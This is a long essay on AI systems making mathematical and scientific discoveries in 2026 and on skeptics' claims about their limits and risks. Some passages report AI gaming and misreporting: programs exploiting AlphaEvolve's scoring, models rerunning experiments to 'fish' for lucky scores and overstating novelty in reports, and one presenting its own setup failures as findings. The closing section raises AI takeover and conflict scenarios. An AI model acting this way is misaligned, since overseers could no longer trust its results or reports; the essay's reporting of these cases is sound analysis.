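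*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how eleven mathematicians from outside Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve over three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. They usually started with short trial runs, looked at pictures of the results, changed the goal or how results were scored, and started again. Several published papers on what they found.

One mathematician using AlphaEvolve wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few flat cuts as possible. The search had stalled, and a developer suspected that the score gave it too little guidance. The mathematician suggested giving partial credit to programs that sliced most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99 percent of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The developer then proposed a large penalty for missed edges, which would let the search explore incomplete solutions while still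 favoring complete ones. The exchange drew on the mathematician's knowledge of the problem and the developer's knowledge of AlphaEvolve.

The participants also had to notice when a high score was worthless. One program, for example, had defined a new kind of list that reported a false length. Several mathematicians said they learned how to state what they wanted only by watching the system exploit loopholes in what they had written.

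Language models already do some of this work. In the study, an assistant turned a short description into a full experiment, including the evaluator, and another model checked the result for known loopholes. One mathematician said they would never have got anywhere if they had needed to write the code themselves. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how much worse AlphaEvolve would have done with less expert users.

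### An early critique of FunSearch

Davis reviewed FunSearch in January 2024, a few weeks after it appeared. His main complaint was that nobody told the model what problem it was working on. It saw two priority functions and wrote a third, millions of times. He argued that a superhuman mathematician could not have used its abilities in the same position, so FunSearch's success gave no evidence of how much mathematics the model knew.

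This criticism of FunSearch's design was fair, and it fits the developers' finding that FunSearch did not benefit from larger models. It largely doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve, whose prompts can describe the problem and which does benefit from stronger models. The Nikodym experiment also shows that the information a model has about a problem can change what it finds. But the comparison with random edits showed that the model's knowledge of code was important even in FunSearch.

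Davis also thought it unlikely that a model could usefully invent its own skeleton, but AlphaEvolve now rewrites whole files, including the search procedure. He saw essentially no reason to expect FunSearch or related methods to help with pressing problems in science and engineering, but AlphaEvolve has helped with Google's data centers and chips, at least by Google's own measurements. He was right that informative scores are important. AlphaEvolve no longer needs a fast evaluator, since it can spend hours evaluating a program, but it still sometimes performs poorly when the score does not reward gradual progress.

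Two of his questions were about how representative the results were. He asked which other problems the team had tried, which the FunSearch paper did not list. Georgiev and colleagues later published all 67 problems they tried, including the failures. He also wondered whether Ellenberg's fruitful exchange with the system would be a one-off, but the work on Nikodym sets, the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture and quantum codes has since followed a similar course.

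He also asked whether the team had tried reinforcement learning. Alhussein Fawzi replied that they had used it to search for constructions directly, which did not scale to large problems, and that using it to search for functions would be an interesting next step. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover have since done this, with better results than the same models achieved without retraining.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute much of FunSearch's success to a preference for short programs, but one objection to this explanation still stands. Davis pointed out that a program of about 40 lines can find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every set of points. It would be about as short as FunSearch's programs, and it would find the true maximum rather than a lower bound. In dimension 8, however, it would have to try about 10^1,975 sets. A preference for short programs is therefore not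 enough to explain the results, because the program also has to finish. FunSearch's evaluator enforced that by stopping every program after 30 seconds.

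## Search carried out inside the model's own reasoning

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, ordinary software stores the candidates and chooses which ones are shown to the model next. The most famous theorems of 2026 came from general-purpose models that make most of those choices themselves as they reason in writing. These theorems are a harder test of the skeptic's argument than a better packing, because specialists had failed for decades to solve some of the problems.

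### Trying and dropping ideas in writing

A reasoning model writes a long working text before it answers, and each token depends on everything before it, including failed attempts. Suppose the model tries to prove a claim for every n by showing that each case follows from the previous one, and gets stuck. If it then writes that its assumption is too weak, it becomes less likely to repeat the same attempt and more likely to try a stronger assumption. In FunSearch, by contrast, a low score only keeps a program from becoming a parent, and the model gets no information about what was wrong with the program.

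Many models can also run code, for example to test a conjecture on small cases before attempting a proof. Developers can run several copies of a model as a team of agents, with some looking for a proof and others for a counterexample or mistakes in a draft. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards encourages all of this, because models reach the right answer more often when they catch their own mistakes while reasoning.

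Catching a mistake requires following the argument. Howard's point that good prediction takes more than word statistics also applies to proofs. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) gives an example from a geometry textbook in which only a reader who has followed the previous page can predict which point the next symbol names. The example shows what excellent prediction would require, but not how close any particular model comes to it.

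A model that judges its own steps will sometimes accept a wrong one. Even a mediocre critic helps a great deal, though Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models cannot verify their own work. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If it writes straight through, about one draft in a million is correct. Now suppose it checks each step, keeps all the right ones, and rejects nine in ten of the wrong ones, retrying each step it rejects. Out of 100 proposed steps, it keeps 50 right ones and 5 wrong ones. About 91 percent of the kept steps are therefore right, and about 15 percent of complete drafts are correct. If only a quarter of its proposed steps were right, the same checking would raise the share of correct drafts from one in a trillion to one in 190.

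The other drafts contain an error that the model has already read and accepted, so someone else has to find it by running a proof checker or reading the proof. Rereading doesn't catch mistakes that the model never recognizes, so the arithmetic is too optimistic where such mistakes occur.

A model that reasons in writing can also change its goal. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked a research version of Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but it drew on decades of work by mathematicians to raise the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. An evaluator that scored only proofs of the hypothesis would have given this attempt no credit. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*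 commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before, though the proof came three months later.

Reasoning can also produce results that program search can't. An evaluator can show that a method is fast by running it, but it can't show that no faster method exists. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.81 steps with Strassen's method and about n^2.79 with AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, although theorists already knew methods with lower exponents. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method whose exponent is as close to 9/4 as one likes, and in November a proof that no method can go below 9/4. Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of computation, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that the lower bound shocked him more than the exact answer did. He had never expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier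 than a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

### Two counterexamples

A unit square grid of n points in the plane has about 2n pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős knew in 1946 that, for large n, some arrangements have slightly more such pairs than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that none has many more, and that for every positive ε the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Romik's *A historic day for mathematics* called the day of the announcement an important milestone in the history of the subject.

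The model's proof derives the arrangements from a deep theorem of number theory. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence used its own AI system to translate the paper into Lean. The Lean version assumes the number theory and proves that the counterexample follows from it, so it certifies the part the model added.

A link from number theory to distances between points in a plane looks like the kind of connection that Dwarkesh Patel found missing in early 2025. It also fits Howard's view that models recombine what people already know, since the theorem came from people.

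The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. The determinant measures how much the map stretches small regions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²), is also a polynomial map.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three dimensions that meets the conjecture's condition but has no inverse. According to Smithsonian's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5. Humans chose the problem. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits another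 mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Claude with work leading to the map. They confirmed the counterexample within about a day in Isabelle, a proof checker unrelated to Lean.

A proof checker was hardly necessary, because a person can verify a counterexample like this one by multiplying out the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, observed that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A rough count supports the point about brute force. A polynomial of degree 5 in three variables has 56 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 168. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 maps to try.

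Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Speyer with explaining the counterexample geometrically four days after the announcement. The map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. A parabola gives a simpler, two-dimensional example. The point (0, −1) lies on two tangents to y = x², which touch the parabola at x = 1 and x = −1. A map that takes a choice of tangent and a position along it, and returns a point in the plane, therefore reaches (0, −1) in two ways and can't have an inverse. This two-dimensional map doesn't refute the conjecture, because its Jacobian determinant is zero along the parabola itself, where the two tangents merge. The counterexample uses the third dimension to keep the determinant constant.

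In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Arno van den Essen (2026) wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had arrived at the map, and showed how someone could have found a counterexample without AI, using only very elementary mathematics. Van den Essen has worked on the conjecture since 1985, so his paper is good evidence that the discovery needed no new theory. But he already knew of a counterexample when he wrote it, and nobody had found the elementary route in the 87 years the conjecture had been open.

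### VP ≠ VNP

A counterexample is a finite object, so a program search could conceivably find one with a good enough scoring function. Proving VP ≠ VNP requires an argument, because the proof must rule out every possible fast method of a certain kind.

The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products, and the two sums differ only in their signs. The determinant's signs allow cancellations that reduce the calculation to a few thousand operations. Nobody knew a similar shortcut for the permanent. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n table must grow faster than any fixed power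 of n.

Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another later the same day. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's version gives a minimum of

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

operations, where Ω hides a constant factor. Any fixed power n^c equals 2^(c log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows c log n however large c is. The true cost may be far higher, since the best known methods take about 2^n steps.

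Both proofs come with Lean versions. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers this a higher standard of certainty than journals normally require. He also expected people to seize on trivial mismatches between the Lean code and the written proofs.

Experts have traced the main parts of the argument to known techniques. According to Fortnow, a variant of Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum splits the problem into two cases, one handled by an argument about the rank of matrices and the other by diagonalization. Diagonalization goes back to the 19th century. Given any list of infinite strings of digits, one can write a new string that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Complexity theorists use the same trick to construct a problem that every fast program gets wrong on at least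 one input. Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but describes the compression step before it as highly nontrivial.

The models didn't follow the plan that specialists had developed for separating the permanent from the determinant, though they may have used published tools. That plan, Geometric Complexity Theory, is a long-running research program based on algebraic geometry and representation theory. Fortnow says Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and Aaronson says neither paper uses the program.

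Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs use similar techniques. If the companies worked independently, their success on the same day suggests that the proof was a combination of available techniques that no one had yet tried.

People had to do more of the checking for another result posted on November 23. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms either used randomness or were very slightly slower. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem. Aaronson quotes the paper's statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual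 intervention". Khanna, Putterman and Song used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra at its high effort settings, which make it reason for longer. They verified the result, then simplified and clarified it.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Here the human contribution was much larger. The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If each prime power up to X has a suitable weight, the weights add up to roughly X, and under the hypothesis the error is never much more than √X. When X is a trillion, that limit is about a million, apart from a logarithmic factor.

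*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the proof, which he announced on November 20, 2026. The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov, who had proved an analogous statement in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted an upper bound on N, the number of solutions to an equation. He built a polynomial of degree D that has a zero repeated m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N is at most D/m. For example, if D is 1,000 and m is 10, there are at most 100 solutions.

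This works because of the repeats, which whole numbers don't seem to have. Derivatives define what it means for a polynomial to be zero m times over at a point, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had noticed two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem and thought they might combine. He guided the work to the right analogous situation for the real problem, where he and Claude replaced the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians, and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

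His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result on what he calls the Stepanov determinant, to November 16. So a result that one company's AI helped produce was a starting point for the other company's proof six weeks later. Training data may limit a model, but a model that can read new results also works from material that earlier models added.

The proof is a library of 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, endorsed the proof the next day. Mathematicians ran it through several independent checkers. There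 is no readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the achievement amazing but tries to limit the conclusions drawn from it. He argues that a brilliant mathematician steered the work, that it relied heavily on Lean and its library of over two million lines, and that nobody has yet identified a new technique in it. He compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't generalize to much else.

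Alpöge's account supports the point about steering, at least for this proof. The spanning tree algorithm is a counterexample to any broader claim that models need a guide of his caliber. The chess comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus made his point about new techniques two days after the announcement. Two days after that, Williams thought the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Alpöge calls some of its ideas new, including one from the toy problem that he found shocking. He knows the proof better than anyone, but he also co-discovered it and works for the company that made the model.

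### What experts say about novelty

The clearest case of a specialist calling an AI's idea new comes from the unique games conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding a solution even slightly better than a standard method guarantees is as hard as solving the problem exactly. For splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, the standard method guarantees about 88 percent of the maximum. OpenAI's proof was part of a large release on October 6, 2026.

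Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof of this conjecture for many years. Aaronson published the messages she sent him on the night of the release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, which writes a solution redundantly so that a tester can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Researchers had a few standard codes, but she wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and called it "some alien craziness" rather than either of the two she would have expected. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known obstacles.

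These were first impressions, and experts may later recognize the code as a variation on a familiar one. Moshkovitz still thought a more natural, known code might also give a proof. But someone who spent years looking for an idea like this is as qualified as anyone to say that it wasn't already in the literature on the problem.

Other results clearly build on earlier human work. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were making progress on the same problem at the time, building on a program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

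The famous results are also only the successes. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the October release included solutions to 372 major open problems, under 10 percent of those OpenAI had given its AI. The AI had therefore tried more than 3,700. That success rate is extraordinary for problems no one else had solved, but the AI could still easily have some kind of limit.

### The skeptic's choice

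The conclusion that a language model cannot discover anything fails whether a skeptic describes these results as new ideas or as combinations of known ones. If the code in the unique games proof is really a new idea, then at least one model does more than apply and combine known procedures, and premise 1 is false. If the code consists of known parts, as the VP ≠ VNP proof largely seems to, premise 1 survives. But then combinations of known procedures can solve problems that stood open for 47, 87 or even 167 years, and premise 2 no longer limits anything that most people would call discovery.

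If we divided the ideas so finely that every proof counted as recombination, premise 1 would be true, but it would also be true of every human mathematician.

The verifier doesn't explain this result well either. Lean probably guided the work by reporting errors, but something else had to write 17 million correct lines.

The skeptic's best reply is that recombination reaches very far but can't solve problems that need a technique nobody has. Fortnow holds roughly this view about P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would find proofs for him within five years. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, but he still believes that P versus NP "requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own".

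Fortnow repeated this after the Riemann proof, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of every neural network, and he says there are no good approaches. He compares pointing language models at the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. VP ≠ VNP doesn't change his mind, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computers.

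This version of the limit is much better than the original. It explains why many problems were solved while most of those that OpenAI tried were not, and it makes a prediction about a named problem that could prove wrong. It also allows nearly everything that the original argument ruled out.

Nobody has been good at telling in advance which problems need a new technique. Williams recalls Tao saying in March 2026 that mathematicians were pretty sure the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Those are the skeptic's two alternatives, and months before the proof Tao couldn't say which it would be. Aaronson thought a lower bound for matrix multiplication would be about as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, and one was found in November. In May, Williamson was still preparing slides to convince mathematicians that language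 models could sometimes be useful.

A commenter named Patrick made a similar objection to Fortnow's December post. He wrote that a few centuries ago, someone could have argued that nobody would ever prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. People eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. Patrick expects AI to do hundreds of years' worth of research in months, and thinks Fortnow's confidence amounts to a bet that people would have failed for hundreds of years too.

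Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far", while Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. Both know the same barriers and read the same proofs in November. A proof by AI would settle their disagreement about timing, but it would refute the skeptic's reply only if specialists analyzed it and found a new technique.

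## Where the problems and the scores come from

People posed all the problems behind the famous proofs of 2026. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on people even more, because someone also has to write the scoring function. A system might therefore go far beyond its training data on every problem it is given and still stop when nobody gives it another. Researchers call a system open-ended if it would keep producing new and learnable results.

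### When a search has nothing left to find

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the point of view of an observer who sees a system's results one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting result number T after seeing the first t results. The system is novel if there is always a less predictable result still to come:

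for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

It is learnable if seeing more results always makes later ones easier to predict:

L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

An open-ended system meets both conditions. A television showing random static doesn't, because it stops surprising the observer once they have learned the statistics of the static. Switching between channels with unrelated statistics keeps the surprises coming, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse would learn nothing from it and an alien expert might find nothing new in it.

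A search with one fixed scoring rule fails the first condition for anyone who cares only about the score. In the puzzle about evenly spaced numbers, the best score goes from eight to nine and stays there. When scores are real numbers, as in circle packing, a search could keep improving forever, but the total improvement has a limit, so the steps must shrink toward zero. Such a search is doing optimization, and it is finished when it reaches the maximum, even if nobody can tell that it has.

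Hughes and colleagues nevertheless list FunSearch among existing open-ended systems. Their definition allows this because a system can be open-ended for a limited time. Mathematicians found FunSearch's programs new and learned from them, as when Jordan Ellenberg noticed the symmetry in its admissible sets. Another of their examples is AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, partly because the tasks were not varied enough.

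AlphaGo avoids a fixed target in another way. It learned Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Human experts found its moves surprising and improved by studying them. But the game never changes, and Hughes and colleagues point out that this kind of self-play can't by itself lead to new science.

A fixed score can also cause a search to stall far below the maximum. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary search, argue that the steps toward an ambitious discovery often look nothing like the discovery, so a search that favors closeness to the goal discards them. Their standard example is a robot in a maze that scores higher the nearer it gets to the exit. It enters a dead end beside the exit and stays there, because every way out first takes it farther from the exit. They propose novelty search, which ignores the exit and rewards the robot for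 ending up somewhere new.

This works well in a maze, which has a limited number of places to go. It is easy to write a program that differs from earlier ones, but nearly all such differences are worthless. Hughes and colleagues think language models can help, because training on human text lets them partly predict which variations people would find interesting.

A better representation can also sometimes overcome a misleading score, as the cap set record shows. FunSearch's best set leaves out some points to make room for more, which is the kind of detour Lehman and Stanley have in mind. FunSearch still found it with a fixed score because it searched over priority functions instead of adding points one at a time. Later systems reward variety only as a way to improve the score that people gave them. AlphaEvolve keeps the best program of each type, and ThetaEvolve penalizes copies.

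### Systems that set some of their own goals

AlphaProof already generated its own problems when it trained on variations of the olympiad problems. But these variations had an obvious purpose, since solving one was useful if it led to a proof of the original.

Inventing a worthwhile concept is harder. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, built a system that poses its own conjectures and tries to prove them, and tested it on an episode from the history of geometry. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 because it has a hole. Mathematicians took more than a century to find a definition of a hole that repaired the conjecture. The resulting concept, homology,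 is now a basic tool for studying shapes.

The modern version divides a surface into triangles and uses two tables, one showing which corners each edge joins and the other showing which edges surround each triangle. Let r₁ and r₂ be the ranks of these tables, which are the numbers of rows left after removing any row that is a combination of the others. Then define

b₀ = V − r₁, b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂, b₂ = F − r₂

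For an ordinary closed surface in one piece, b₀ and b₂ are both 1, and b₁ is twice the number of holes. The ranks cancel in the sum b₀ − b₁ + b₂, leaving V − E + F. This explains both results above, since a cube gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and a picture frame gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

The system received such tables for a collection of surfaces and some linear algebra. It had to formulate both versions of Euler's number and connect them, and it succeeded. When the researchers removed parts of the system, the results supported their view that useful concepts come from the interplay of conjecture and proof.

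This rediscovery is impressive, but it depended heavily on the tables. Once someone describes a surface by which edges bound which triangles, defining homology takes only a few steps of linear algebra. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge using a modern presentation of the data. They also chose a concept that mathematicians already value, because nobody knows how to score how interesting a new one is. Proposed formulas for "interestingness" are still rudimentary, and most systems that generate conjectures rely on experts' intuition about a particular field.

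The broadest test of agents that run their own research ended in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents in 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, reviewing each other's work and founding a journal. People chose the research topics and set the budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies were experiments on language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the agents could check results by running code. They seem to have taken checking seriously, since 20 of 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

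Raters then compared the agents' studies with recent human preprints without knowing which were which. According to Torres's *No. 036* (2026), the raters scored the agents' work higher for rigor but lower for novelty and significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) adds that the agents still needed human guidance.

The setup may account for part of the low scores. An experiment on a small model is unlikely to be very significant. Also, people usually write a paper because they have an idea, whereas the agents had to find something to say about an assigned topic. But the pattern is what one would expect if checking drives quality, because the agents could run code to test whether a number was right but had no similar test of whether it mattered.

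### What people still supply

In mathematics, at least, AI systems could work on existing problems for a long time without posing new ones. Yao and colleagues collected 12,151 records of research problems from 62 sources, the oldest posed in 1611. The sources list about half as open. The team's benchmark includes 110 solved problems. AI is credited with the key mathematics in 14 of the 34 solutions from the first half of 2026 and in 41 of the 76 from the next three months. These shares are probably too high for mathematics as a whole, because the team drew partly on AI companies' own announcements.

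Someone also has to turn a problem into a task that a search can work on. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives the example of kissing numbers, where AlphaEvolve did better in search mode than when experts asked for a set of points directly. The assistant that sets up experiments now has this kind of knowledge in its prompt, so people no longer have to supply all of it. But in internal tests, the users' descriptions and the assistant's setups were both sometimes not fully correct on the first attempt.

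Judging whether a result matters may be the hardest thing to automate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing experiments to pursue them. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

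Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on another round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any loop that relies on a model's judgment instead of a score.

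The gap in these results may not last. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November, 17 points more than its predecessor a month earlier, if the two rounds are comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 65 percent, although it is about equal to Fable 5.2 on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, so ordinary benchmarks mostly fail to measure whatever makes Fable better at this kind of work.

### When checking is slow or impossible

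Discovery also gets harder when there is a score but each measurement takes a lot of computing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with SDPO, a method researchers had recently published in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO before.

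GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gains after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Each test of an idea required a training run, so the models could run far fewer tests than FunSearch, which evaluated about a million programs. Scores also varied by chance, and both models exploited this by repeating nearly identical runs until some scored well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models then wrote reports that made their methods sound newer than they were.

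Two newer models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, failed to match the SDPO paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. This was a single task, and developers have since released stronger models, but it contrasts with the proofs of the same year. Lean can check a long proof with little compute and returns the same result every time.

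In biology, there may be no computable score for what people most want to know. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the find as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. A program can easily confirm that the pattern is in the databases, but someone has to produce the enzymes in a laboratory and test them to learn what they do. Their function was still unknown in early October. The agents had found a good candidate for an experiment, which is roughly the starting point of a discovery system's first cycle.

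It is also unclear whether the find was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

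Both could be right. Two groups often find the same thing at about the same time, and if that happened here, the agents did as well as a specialist laboratory. But if people steered them toward the right part of the databases, much of the credit belongs to whoever knew where to look. No automatic check can show which happened, because the answer depends on unpublished work and on what people told the agents.

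### People inherit their problems too

Individual human researchers also recombine known ideas, and most of them work on problems somebody else posed. A mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would still have discovered something, even though Riemann thought of the question. So the fact that AI systems get their problems from people doesn't show that they can't discover anything.

The reply is less convincing if the claim is that these systems could take over research entirely. Most researchers never pose an important new problem, but some must, or the field would run out of problems. Sometimes the existing question is the wrong one. Aggarwal and colleagues mention Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of deciding whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. Mathematicians solved it by proving that no such method exists, and the work led to new ideas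 in logic and number theory. A search loop that scored programs by how well they decided such equations could have run forever without finding a perfect program, because none exists.

Models can already change a question when they have a larger goal. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, it proved a weaker result about the zeros. OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture apparently needed a new kind of code. In both cases, the model could use the problem people had chosen to tell whether the new idea was useful. There is no quick way to test a concept invented without such a problem. Aggarwal and colleagues describe concepts as becoming important through use, which can take decades.

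The fair comparison is therefore between a community of agents and a community of researchers. So far the main evidence is the twelve-week experiment, in which the agents did worse on novelty. Twelve weeks is very short compared with the 137 years between Euler's conjecture and Henri Poincaré's proof of the corrected version. The experiment provides some evidence about the agents of 2026 but little about what a larger or longer-lived community could do.

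People and AI systems together may already form an open-ended system, as long as people learn enough from the results to ask new questions. AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets led to new mathematics in this way. But a stream of correct proofs that nobody can follow would fail Hughes and colleagues' second condition for a human observer, however surprising the theorems were. Torres reports one such case, in which mathematicians in the GRH Polymath project are trying to extract a readable proof from a formally verified one that no one yet understands.

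## What discovery by search means for claims of limited risk

The last step of the skeptic's argument is that limits on what language models can discover also limit the harm they can do. On this view, if a model only applies procedures that people already know, it can't invent a new weapon, a new way into a computer system or a better design for its successor. It can therefore only do harm that people can already do and have had time to prepare for.

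This is one of several arguments that a technical barrier will keep AI from becoming very powerful. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call such a future a "technical plateau", in which the science is too hard for anyone to build an AI that could threaten human survival. They mention Gary Marcus as a prominent skeptic of the idea that scaling up language models will produce general intelligence.

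A technical plateau, as Cappelen and colleagues define it, must rule out both AI that could destroy humanity by itself and AI that a terrorist group could use to do so. They point out that surviving this way requires very little of people. Anyone who counts on a plateau therefore has little reason to prepare in case it doesn't happen.

The argument that models limited to known procedures pose limited danger has two weak points. First, the limit applies to the model alone, and a model combined with a search loop and a verifier can reach results that it would almost never reach by itself. Second, many harms require no discovery. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AIs of roughly human ability in control of much of the economy and of weapons. A conflict between those AIs and people could end very badly even if none of the AIs were a genius.

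### Harm by familiar methods

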